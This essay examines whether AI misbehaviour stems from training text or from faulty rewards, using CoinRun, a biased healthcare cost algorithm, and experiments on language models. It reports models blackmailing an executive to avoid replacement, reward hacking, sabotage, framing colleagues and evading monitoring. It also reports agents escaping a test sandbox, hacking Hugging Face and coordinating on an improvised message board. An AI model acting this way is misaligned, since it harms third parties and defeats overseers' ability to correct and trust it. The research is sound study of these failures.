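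The team then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, and the rates fell to 13% and 46%. In conversation, the first copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

In both CoinRun and the shipping world, the 2% of examples that distinguished between two goals had a large effect, improving behaviour in CoinRun and worsening it in the shipping world. The systems are too different for the matching figure to mean much, but the reason is probably the same. If 98% of the examples fit both goals, training on them favours neither, and the remaining 2% can decide which goal the system learns. Pretraining text can matter a lot when the fine-tuning examples are truly ambiguous, but it matters much less when they aren't.

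Tiebreakers may still be useful, because real fine-tuning leaves many things unspecified. Baines and colleagues confirmed that the documents helped in the email test. When 2% of the fine-tuning answers were bad, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them. In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a Google DeepMind team gave Gemini 3 Flash both kinds of training and found that the chat fine-tuning was effective at making the traits hold up in new situations.

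### Was it a data fault after all?

Training the coin agent on more varied levels removed most of the failure, even with the same reward and algorithm. Under the test of cause, this partly supports blaming the data. Shah and colleagues also list more diverse training data first among the general remedies.

They also distinguish incorrect feedback from underspecified feedback, which is correct but compatible with several goals. The difference matters when looking for the fault. An inspector who checked each CoinRun level would have found a correctly scored coin in every one. The flaw was that the coin's position didn't vary across the levels, and the inspector would have needed some reason to check for that. Every training set holds a huge number of things constant in this way. Shah's team imagines a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid pandemic, which learns to book restaurant tables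 when it should have learned to arrange whatever its user prefers.

A learner may not need more data of the same kind, either, if it makes better use of what it has. In another of Shah's games, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields to protect itself. The team trained it in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. The short games did contain the information needed to tell the goals apart, since the agent had gained points from apples and never from shields, but it hadn't needed to use that information. Training in games of 100 steps fixed the problem.

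*CoinRun* reports a fix that used a different algorithm. The agent trained first on the usual levels, with the coin at the right, and then on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no rewards. After this training, it went for the coin. The change of algorithm may not fully explain the improvement, because the data changed too. The new levels showed the agent that the coin could be somewhere other than the end of the level, though nobody had to tell it which of the two to pursue.

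The data were a cause of the coin agent's failure, and the advice to add more levels was good. But people can usually tell what a data set lacked only after something has gone wrong, and the failure still counts as an error of inference because every coin was scored correctly.

### One sum, two descriptions

The second argument concerns the line between data and objective. Most training minimises an average loss, which one can write as

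*L*(*θ*) = Σ *p*(*z*) ℓ(*z*, *θ*),

where *z* is an example, *p*(*z*) is its share of the training data, and ℓ(*z*, *θ*) is the loss on that example of a model with parameters *θ*. The share belongs to the data and the loss to the objective. But the sum contains only their product, so doubling an example's share has the same effect as doubling its loss.

Suppose a data set has 900 examples from one group of people and 100 from another, and the model's average loss is *a* on the first group and *b* on the second. The total loss is 900*a* + 100*b*, which gives the larger group nine times the influence. One engineer corrects this by changing the objective, multiplying every loss in the smaller group by 9, so the total becomes 900*a* + 900*b*. A second engineer leaves the objective alone and repeats each of the smaller group's examples so that it appears nine times in the data. The total is again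 900*a* + 900*b*. Because the two totals are equal for every setting of the parameters, the same models minimise both.

If a model trained on unbalanced data without any correction serves the smaller group badly, one engineer can say that the objective failed to account for the imbalance, and another can say that the data were unbalanced. No measurement on the finished model could show that either is wrong. Part of the dispute between LeCun and Gebru over PULSE, a program that sharpened images of faces, was of this kind.

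The equivalence covers only how much each example counts. Nine copies of the data from 100 people contain no more information than one copy, whereas data from 800 new people would include cases the model hadn't seen. Reweighting also can't make up for missing examples. The original CoinRun levels always had the coin in the same place, so there were no levels with it elsewhere to give more weight to. And if a model is flexible enough to fit every example exactly, its loss is zero with or without reweighting, so reweighting may change very little.

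### A grader as a filter

Reinforcement learning might seem to be out of reach of this argument, since there a score openly drives the training. But a score can also work by selecting data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the formulas for the two kinds of training. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training on demonstrations.) To imitate a demonstrated answer *y* to a request *x*, training moves the parameters in the direction

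∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*),

where *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to that answer, and ∇ stands for the direction that raises it fastest. In reinforcement learning the model writes *y* itself, and training moves the parameters by

*r*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*),

where *r* is the reward. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the failed attempts contribute nothing, and each attempt that passed has exactly the same effect as a demonstration. The model makes some attempts, the grader throws out the failures, and the model imitates what is left.

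Some developers use a check for success to choose the training data. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a paper on robot control, includes a comparison in which researchers ran a robot's control model 30 times on each simulated task and then fine-tuned it on its successful runs. If the check in such a set-up wrongly passes failed runs, the model will learn from them.

A faulty grader can quickly spoil training data, as a hypothetical example shows. In 1,000 attempts at a set of programming tasks, a model solves the task honestly 300 times, cheats 100 times by writing out the answers the test expects, and fails 600 times. A grader that can't detect the cheating passes 400 attempts. Cheats make up 10% of the attempts but 25% of the passes, which the model then learns to imitate. On harder tasks, where the model might solve only 10 in 1,000 honestly and still cheat on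 100, about 91% of the passes would be cheats. Someone who didn't know where these passes came from would call them a badly contaminated data set.

Reward and imitation match exactly only for a single step, using fresh attempts by the current model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) analyses the case where a developer collects attempts once, from an older version of the model, and keeps imitating the ones that passed. Let *u* be the new model's probability of making a given attempt, divided by the old model's. The new model's pass rate is the average of *u* over all the old attempts, counting failures as zero. Imitation raises the average of log *u* over the passes. Since *u* is never less than 1 + log *u*, this pushes up a lower bound on the pass rate. The bound equals the pass rate at the start, when *u* is 1. Once an attempt has become ten times as likely, *u* is 10 but 1 + log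 *u* is only about 3.3, so the bound is a poor guide to the pass rate after the model has changed a lot.

Reward also does more than filter examples if failures score below zero, because the model then learns what to avoid too. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that these negative examples can severely damage a model, and that removing them makes training stable but turns it back into a form of reward-weighted imitation.

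The more important difference for repairs is where the next batch of data comes from. If people wrote the cheating examples, deleting them once would get rid of them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new attempts and the same grader passes new cheats, so the developer would have to clean every batch. A fixed rule for doing so is, in effect, a better grader. Over-optimisation can be described in much the same way, as a data set that can get worse with each round of selection. A faulty grader therefore does produce bad training data, but the lasting repair is to fix the grader.

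### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A well-known failure in American health care shows how both descriptions can fit a real system. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so they use software to predict who will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used tool with access to its inputs, objective and predictions, which outsiders can rarely obtain.

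The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients whose risk score was at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. The researchers simulated a fair version by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

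The tool did not use race as an input. It was trained to use one year's insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the next year, and it did this well, with about equal accuracy for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 and White patients' care cost $4,995. The records were also sound, since insurance claims measure costs well.

But the programme was for people who were ill, and cost reflects illness only through the care people receive. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, though all the patients had insurance. The paper suggests that poverty, transport, work and childcare may still have kept some from seeing a doctor, and that discrimination by doctors and patients' mistrust of them may have played a part. If one group receives less care for the same illness,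 an accurate forecast of cost will understate that group's needs.

To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors in the same way on the same patients, changing only the quantity they predicted. The table shows the patients each predictor placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
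|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| **Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays)** | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| **Active chronic conditions** | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. It also made the tool somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, a loss for a hospital that wants to save money. The 26.7% share is still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance.

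The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced future cost as the prediction target with an index that combined cost and health, and kept the sample, the inputs and the training process the same. This was an unusually clean test of cause for a real system. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

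It is less clear whether the change was to the data or to the objective. By the test in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the objective was wrong, because unlimited and perfect cost records would have led to the same harm. Obermeyer's team described the remedy as changing "the data we feed the algorithm", meaning the labels, which are the answers it learns to predict. But a label is both a column in the data set and a term in the loss. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the label, a programmer can replace cost with illness by editing either the column or the formula and get the same model.

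Later medical papers classify this kind of fault differently. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* puts the cost case under "model definition and design". *Toward equitable digital health* separates biased training data, poor choice of input features and biased objectives, and uses the case as an example of poor features, although the main problem was with the output. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* treats inadequate proxies in general as measurement errors, which would make this a data fault. All three describe much the same mechanism and differ mostly in how they classify it.

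In a comment reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus go further back and blame the racism that has kept Black patients from treatment. They add that a data set alone generally can't show which causes produced it. Here, nothing in the cost column shows that it understates illness. Obermeyer's team found this out by comparing costs with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

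### Who can change what

The distinction between data and objective matters in practice because two changes can be equivalent on paper even though different people are able to make them. The hospital's billing staff controlled the cost records, but checking them would not have helped any patients, since the records were right. The manufacturer chose what to predict, so it could fix most of the problem without collecting any new kind of record. Telling the manufacturer that the objective was wrong would have been much more useful than telling it that the data were biased, which might have led it to look for errors in the claims.

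Doctors also had some influence over who enrolled. The software referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could look at the records and recommend them for the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, so the doctors' judgement corrected very little. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* interprets the case as a series of possible gaps in knowledge. Data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would distort a cost-based proxy, compliance staff may not have known how to audit for it, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could result from too little treatment in the past.

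Each of those gaps has its own remedy, and some require few resources. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for comparing possible labels before anyone builds the full system. Using the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, the method identified the least biased of the three labels in the hospital case. Someone also has to choose which risk factors go into the prediction, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines that choice.

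The same division of labour applies to the model that cheats on programming tasks. Its problem can be described as bad data, but it is the person who wrote the grader, rather than the people who assembled the pretraining text, who can stop the grader from passing cheats.

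## Experiments that separate the effect of text from the effect of reward

Contaminated training data and a grader that accepts cheating can produce the same harmful behaviour in a language model, so examining the finished model rarely shows which was the cause. Researchers can instead train copies of a model that differ only in the text or only in the reward. This should help settle the main disagreement about language models, which is whether their harmful behaviour comes from the text they are trained on or from what is rewarded. Several teams published such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Most changed the text and kept the later training the same, and a few changed the reward.

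### The simulated blackmail test

Much of the argument is about a single test, which Anthropic described in 2025. A model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email for a fictional company. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle plans to replace it that day and is having an affair. In the main version, Alex also has instructions to serve American interests, while the company is adopting a more global outlook. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the emails rule out gentler options. For instance, colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive is out of contact.

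Anthropic ran the test 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. This table shows how often five of the models blackmailed Kyle.

| Model | Threat of replacement and conflicting goal | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 79% | 66% | 0% |

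Each row covers one model, so differences within a row must come from the situation. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Kyle when it faced only the threat, but it did in 80 of 100 runs when it faced both the threat and the conflict. Differences between rows come from training, but the developers used different text and different rewards, so the test can't show which of the two mattered.

The situation is contrived. Anthropic revised the prompts repeatedly to make two of its own models misbehave more often, and it knew of no such misbehaviour in real use. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This is evidence against the explanation that the models recognised a test and played along, although what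 a model writes is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour.

Newer models do better. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's blackmail test and similar tests. This doesn't mean the wider problem has gone. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced four newer case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers.

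### Models that read different things about AI

Alex Turner suggested that gloomy writing about AI in pretraining data could make AI behave badly. Testing this properly requires pretraining models from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* does this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most mentions of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems that faced temptation and behaved badly, and the other's described AI systems that behaved well. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, film plots and other kinds of writing.

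To measure the effect, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on works about AI safety. Each question describes a dilemma and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The model answers with a single letter. The team wrote thousands of documents to match each of 2,671 questions. It wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, so those questions show whether an effect carried over to new situations.

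All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference tuning. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action. It includes an extra model trained on the bad examples only in the last 9% of pretraining.

| What the model read | Matched questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
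|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| **AI text removed** | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| **Bad examples throughout** | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| **Bad examples near the end only** | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| **Good examples throughout** | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, including on questions with no matching documents, and most of the benefit survived post-training. Removing text about AI helped less. It's also hard to know which part of the removal helped, because the filter flagged any document that used terms such as "large language models", whether or not it was negative about AI. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and those removed included a news report about military ethics and a robot that looks for land mines.

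Spreading bad examples through the whole of training raised the rate by only 6 points on the matched questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. Each condition had only one training run, so a difference of that size may be chance. Concentrating the bad examples near the end of training had a much clearer effect, with about a tenth as many tokens. After post-training, that model was still about 10 points worse than the ordinary model on the matched questions and 9 points worse on the held-out ones. This is the study's best evidence that training on text about badly behaved AI can do lasting harm.

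Oddly, the model given bad examples throughout behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may resemble the finding that early exposure to abuse in 4chan posts made abuse easier to suppress later. Their documents would fit this explanation, because even the bad ones describe the option the AI rejected, which may help a model distinguish it from the one the AI chose. But the improvement began before post-training. The model's rate of harmful behaviour fell substantially early in midtraining, the later stage of pretraining, although the share of bad documents stayed the same, and the team can't explain why. Midtraining also introduced practice with multiple-choice questions, so part of the change could come from the model learning that format.

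A larger difficulty is that each question has two options, so a model that always guessed would choose the bad option about 50% of the time. A small model that guessed on 80% of the questions and chose well on the rest would score 40%, close to the ordinary model's 45%. That 45% therefore doesn't mean that the model is inclined to do wrong nearly half the time, since it may often fail to interpret the question. The rates of 67% and 9% are more informative because they are far from chance in opposite directions.

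To check that the questions have a recognisable bad answer, the team gave them to GPT-5.2, which chose that answer less than 1% of the time under ordinary instructions and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. But this also shows that a model that understands the test can easily choose either way. Choosing a letter is much easier than behaving well over hours of work with real tools, and models of this size can't do that kind of work anyway.

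The effect seems fairly narrow. The documents closely resembled the test questions, and the models hardly differed on a questionnaire about five broad personality traits. The team also tried fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a kind and steadfast AI companion. These stories had much less effect than the matched documents. Tice and colleagues think too much of the fiction may be plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply a lesson from an adventure story to a high-stakes decision.

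Within those limits, the study shows that text about AI changes what a model chooses. It can't show that rewards matter less, because every model had the same post-training and none went through reinforcement learning.

### Why Claude 4 blackmailed

Kutasov and colleagues started with a failure, blackmail by Anthropic's Claude 4 models, and looked for its cause. Of the three explanations they considered, they favour the one in which gaps in safety training let habits from pretraining appear in the models' behaviour.

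Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. The blackmail test gives it an email account and leaves it to act alone. One proposed explanation is that the model had learned little about how to behave in that setting, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI tend to go.

In a similar test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Safety training had shaped a character named Claude, so a different name may have moved the model closer to the AI characters in its pretraining text. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

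The team also tried to fill the gap by changing conversations from its safety training by reinforcement learning. It left the users' requests as they were but added more varied instructions, along with descriptions of tools that were of no use for the requests. Even so, the model improved faster on the blackmail test and others like it. This supports the idea that the earlier training had tied good behaviour too closely to plain chat.

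The most detailed results come from changing the examples that Claude Sonnet 4 learned from. In three tests, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and at the start it did so 22% of the time on average. Researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests and kept only answers in which the assistant resisted temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with an added instruction, for example to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing in these answers, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. With the best version of the instruction, the rate fell to about 3%.

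The actions in both sets of examples were correct, so the difference must come from the reasons. This makes sense if learning from an example involves inferring why the assistant acted as it did. An assistant that ignores a chance to blackmail someone might have good values or might not have noticed the chance, and including its reasons in the example reduces that ambiguity.

Training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model never has to resist temptation itself in these conversations. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and the rate was 19% when the team skipped this step.

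All of these experiments changed the text and kept the reward the same, so they give good evidence that text can repair the behaviour. The evidence that Claude 4's rewards didn't cause it is weaker. The team trained four versions of a smaller Claude model by reinforcement learning and found that behaviour improved in all of them, including one with no special preparation. The team concluded that the blackmail did not come from anything the model had learned from safety training or training in other skills. But these runs used only environments that target harmlessness, which are the least likely to reward misconduct, and left out the coding tasks and other work that might have taught the model to get results by any means.

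One result suggests that the reward was part of the problem, along with the examples. The team tried selecting training answers by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, which supplies the reward in training on human preferences. This worked worse than the simple filter that had produced the 15%. The team thinks the preference model was poor at identifying good conduct in such scenarios. If so, covering these scenarios in reinforcement learning with the same model might not have helped much.

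Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods "are not a replacement for good RL training," and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

### Reading about cheating

Training text can still affect how readily a model cheats. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), using two sets of invented documents about Claude. One set says that Claude reward hacks whenever it has the chance, and the other says that it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking in general terms without demonstrating it, so a model can't learn to cheat by copying examples from them.

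The team continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models on documents about either a cheating Claude or an honest one. It then gave them tasks with a temptation to cut corners, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, where the hack is to exaggerate its features and play down reported problems. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about cheating, and fell from 4.7% to 3.5% after those about honesty. In a model from the Haiku family, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% and fell from 4.1% to 2.9%, respectively. But one model in the series didn't get worse after training on the documents about cheating, and the smallest didn't get better after training on those about honesty.

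The effects were modest, even though the model was trained on a very large amount of text about cheating, about 150 million tokens, all at the end of pretraining. Realistic post-training then removed the most severe behaviour, including attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's answers, and left only slight differences in milder behaviour. AI Futures Project relied on this result when it argued that self-fulfilling prophecies are not a serious worry.

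A smaller experiment by the same team complicates that conclusion. The team took fine-tuned models that showed very little sign of seeking reward and trained them by reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted cheats as well as honest solutions. All of the models began to cheat more, but those earlier trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about getting reward far more often than the rest. The text therefore influenced what the models learned from a bad reward, even though its effect had seemed to disappear.

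In this experiment, the reward increased cheating whatever text the model had read, while the text affected the model's reasoning when it cheated. This could matter outside training, since a model that cheats because it is thinking about its score may look for ways to cheat in situations where a narrow habit would not apply. But the team used only one grader, so the result doesn't show what effect the same text would have had under one that didn't reward cheating.

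### The same training with the cheats disabled

Measuring the effect of an exploitable grader requires running the same training with a grader that can't be fooled. Golechha, Black and Bloom did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported that models which learned to reward hack on its coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't repeat that work on Claude, so the team used the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion).

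The models practised on programming contest problems, with most of the reward depending on whether their code passed the tests. The team left three loopholes in the grading. One let a program exit early with the code that signals success. A model is unlikely to discover such tricks by itself, so the team revealed them in one of two ways. In some runs, the team described the loopholes in the prompt and instructed the model not to use them. In others, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the model had earlier trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. Comparison runs used the same training with the loopholes closed.

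When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to use them under most settings, despite the instruction. When only the documents described them, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. After training, the team gave the models six tests of misbehaviour unrelated to the contest problems and averaged the results.

The misbehaviour was uneven across tests. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on the documents averaged 12.8% across six tests in one run and 10.0% in another that differed only in its random seed. Most of this came from a test of whether the model will frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time in the first run and 39% in the second. In the first run, that test contributed about 10.8 of the 12.8 points, and the rate on each of the other tests was at most 5.5%. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged about 6% in both runs.

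The 32-billion-parameter model scored clearly worse when it could cheat than in the runs where the loopholes were closed. For the smaller Olmo the difference was less certain, because it also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour when it could not cheat. Of the models that learned about the loopholes from the prompt, most got worse on two of the tests, and the largest GPT-OSS model barely changed. So an exploitable grader can cause wider misbehaviour, but in these experiments it didn't do so reliably, and the effect was mostly confined to a couple of tests. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code, the original method of producing emergent misalignment, raised the same 32-billion-parameter model's score by about 4 points.

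Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised the misbehaviour score in the larger model of each family. Anthropic had seen no such rise in its own work. The documents described ways of cheating but did not deliberately link them with other bad conduct. A comparison with models trained on as many documents about a harmless subject would help, because almost any further training might weaken a model's earlier habits. The exposure was also extreme, since the team didn't mix these documents with ordinary text.

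The team also came close to varying text and reward together by accident, when a configuration error gave some of the models trained on the documents the prompt describing the loopholes as well. Comparing these with models that had the same prompt but no documents gives a rough measure of the documents' effect. The smaller Olmo model scored about 4% without the documents, and 10.1% and 14.8% in two runs with them. The larger Olmo scored 6.4% without them and 5.6% with them. The larger GPT-OSS model, which had both the documents and the prompt, misbehaved less than before. The comparison is confounded because the models with documents started from an earlier stage of training and had different instruction training, but it gives little support to the idea that bad text and bad reward always make each other worse.

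### A larger model trained to cheat

The institute's models were much smaller than leading commercial systems and were trained on one kind of problem. Anthropic ran an experiment closer to commercial training. It used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of its Opus series on 80 of its own production environments that it knew were hackable. It wanted to imitate a company that had made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

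After the model learned to cheat, it did worse things in simulations, such as tampering with its own reward and trying to evade safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Its reasoning often focused heavily on getting a high score. However, it behaved well in tests that had no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, and Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself.

After the cyber incidents of 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that compared this model with eight others in a simplified simulation of one of the incidents. Each model must find a hidden piece of text in a security exercise, but it can't do so honestly. It learns that exploiting an unrelated weakness doesn't count as a solution. It can still get the text by breaking into an internal system, using that system to upload a malicious file to a simulated outside company, stealing an access token, and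 reading private data. It may also find notes from other agents explaining how to do this.

The model trained to reward hack attacked the outside company in 38% of its runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%), while the eight ordinary Claude models never attacked it. The exploits were deliberately simple, so the test measured willingness more than skill.

The eight ordinary models are an imperfect comparison because they differ from the cheating model in many other ways. A better comparison is the cheating model before it was trained on hackable tasks. It never made an unauthorised attack in Anthropic's simulations, so the extra training is the likely cause. Within that training, the cause could be the loopholes or simply the large amount of additional reinforcement learning. The institute's method, which uses the same training with the loopholes closed, would separate those two possibilities.

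The zeros for the ordinary models are not very reassuring. In another of Anthropic's simulations, where the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, ordinary Claude models took at least one severely harmful action in 12% to 82% of runs, depending on the model. An automated tester was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in normal use. But they show that a model can do serious harm in a simulation without being deliberately trained to cheat. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is also the main reason some of its models try to escape from restricted environments more than others.

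### Varying text and reward together

The experiments on text and those on reward explain different harms. Text made a difference when a model faced a situation that its later training had hardly covered, such as the threat of replacement in the blackmail test. Anthropic's experiment with hackable tasks is relevant to cases where a model goes too far to reach a goal it can't reach honestly. It would be a poor explanation of the blackmail, because the model that learned to cheat on those tasks showed no sign of self-preservation. Stories about well-behaved AI probably wouldn't fix that cheating, and Kutasov's team doesn't expect them to.

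Misbehaviour that spreads from cheating to something unrelated, like framing a colleague, is harder to attribute to text or reward. A faulty grader can start the cheating, but whether it spreads may depend on what the model has read about AIs that cheat, which would fit the explanation of emergent misalignment as a change of character. The institute's mixed results don't settle this.

To settle whether text or reward explains harmful behaviour, a laboratory would have to vary both in the same experiment on a model of the largest size, which none of these teams did. It would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text without accounts of AI misbehaving and cheating. The filter would have to keep neutral writing about AI, unlike the one in *Alignment Pretraining*. Each pretrained model would then go through the same reinforcement learning twice, once with graders that can be fooled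 and once with repaired ones. The laboratory would give all four resulting models the blackmail test, or a newer test that they couldn't have read about, as well as tasks that no one can complete honestly.

Let *h* be the rate of harm in each version. The part of the harm that appears only when text and reward are both bad is

*I* = *h*(both bad) − *h*(bad text only) − *h*(bad reward only) + *h*(neither bad).

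With the invented rates used earlier to illustrate the test of cause, *I* is 40 − 5 − 5 + 1, or 31 points. In the real experiment, one could measure the effects of text and reward separately and add them up if *I* were near zero, but not if it were large.

A reliable estimate of *I* would take many runs. *I* combines four measured rates, so if all four are equally uncertain, its standard error is twice that of a single rate. The two runs of the smaller Olmo model differed only in their random seed, but their results on the framing test were 26 points apart. If the standard deviation between runs of the same version were 10 points, one run of each version would give *I* a standard error of 20 points, which is too large to detect even an effect of 31 points with confidence. Four runs of each would reduce it to 10 points.

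Training one model from start to finish cost about $35,000 in *Alignment Pretraining*, so sixteen separate models at that scale would cost about $560,000 before any large-scale reinforcement learning. For a leading system, even the two pretraining runs would cost far more. Smaller models can't safely replace larger ones in these experiments, because the results seem to depend on model size. In the institute's work, documents alone affected only the larger model of each family. Fiction did little for the small models that Tice's team trained, but it improved Claude's behaviour.

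A design that needs less compute would start from one finished pretraining run and add different documents near the end, where they have the strongest immediate effect. The laboratory could then train each version with a sound grader and with a faulty one, repeating only the later training. This would show how extra text affects a model just before it is trained on a bad reward, but not how the model would have turned out without the stories, because they would already be in the pretraining data that every copy shares.

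## What investigators concluded about the 2026 cyber incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' computers during testing. The two companies hold the models, the transcripts and the training records, so they are better placed than anyone to explain the break-ins. But nobody can repeat the models' entire training with different text or repaired graders to check those explanations.

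All the models were taking tests of hacking skill, which companies run to learn how dangerous a model could be. The companies switch off some safeguards for these tests to see everything the model can do. The tests require models to attack computers, so the investigators had to explain why the models attacked computers that were not part of the tests.

### OpenAI's explanation

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while trying to pass a test called ExploitGym. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

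OpenAI's technical report puts much of the blame on reward hacking that training had reinforced. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the page had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time there and was also rewarded. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from past training and found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model. Probing of off-limits infrastructure also rose during one of those runs.

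One would expect such a rise if the rewards were responsible. However, a model also gets more capable during training and might find more loopholes for that reason alone. The UK AI Security Institute controlled for this in its experiments by repeating the training with the loopholes closed, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

The second cause was a set of tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These 198 are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

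OpenAI also blames the research model's persistence. It had trained the model to keep working for a long time, which is useful in most jobs, and the model rarely gave up. Agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the message board. Because OpenAI set the allowance, this comparison is closer to an experiment than the figures on unsolved tasks, where difficulty and time spent are hard to separate.

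The message board needs a different explanation, because the agents were supposed to be working alone. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they extended this cooperation to other channels when the tool was switched off. It says training then reinforced the habit. The evidence for reinforcement is mixed. In the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about level, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

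OpenAI's explanation includes several kinds of fault. A grader that rewards cheating is a faulty objective. Learning from an approved tool to pass notes elsewhere is a faulty inference. A task with a missing file can count as bad data or as a bad objective, since the developer could either supply the file or reward the model for reporting that it was missing. OpenAI does not name pretraining text as a cause, although its planned remedies include changes to pretraining.

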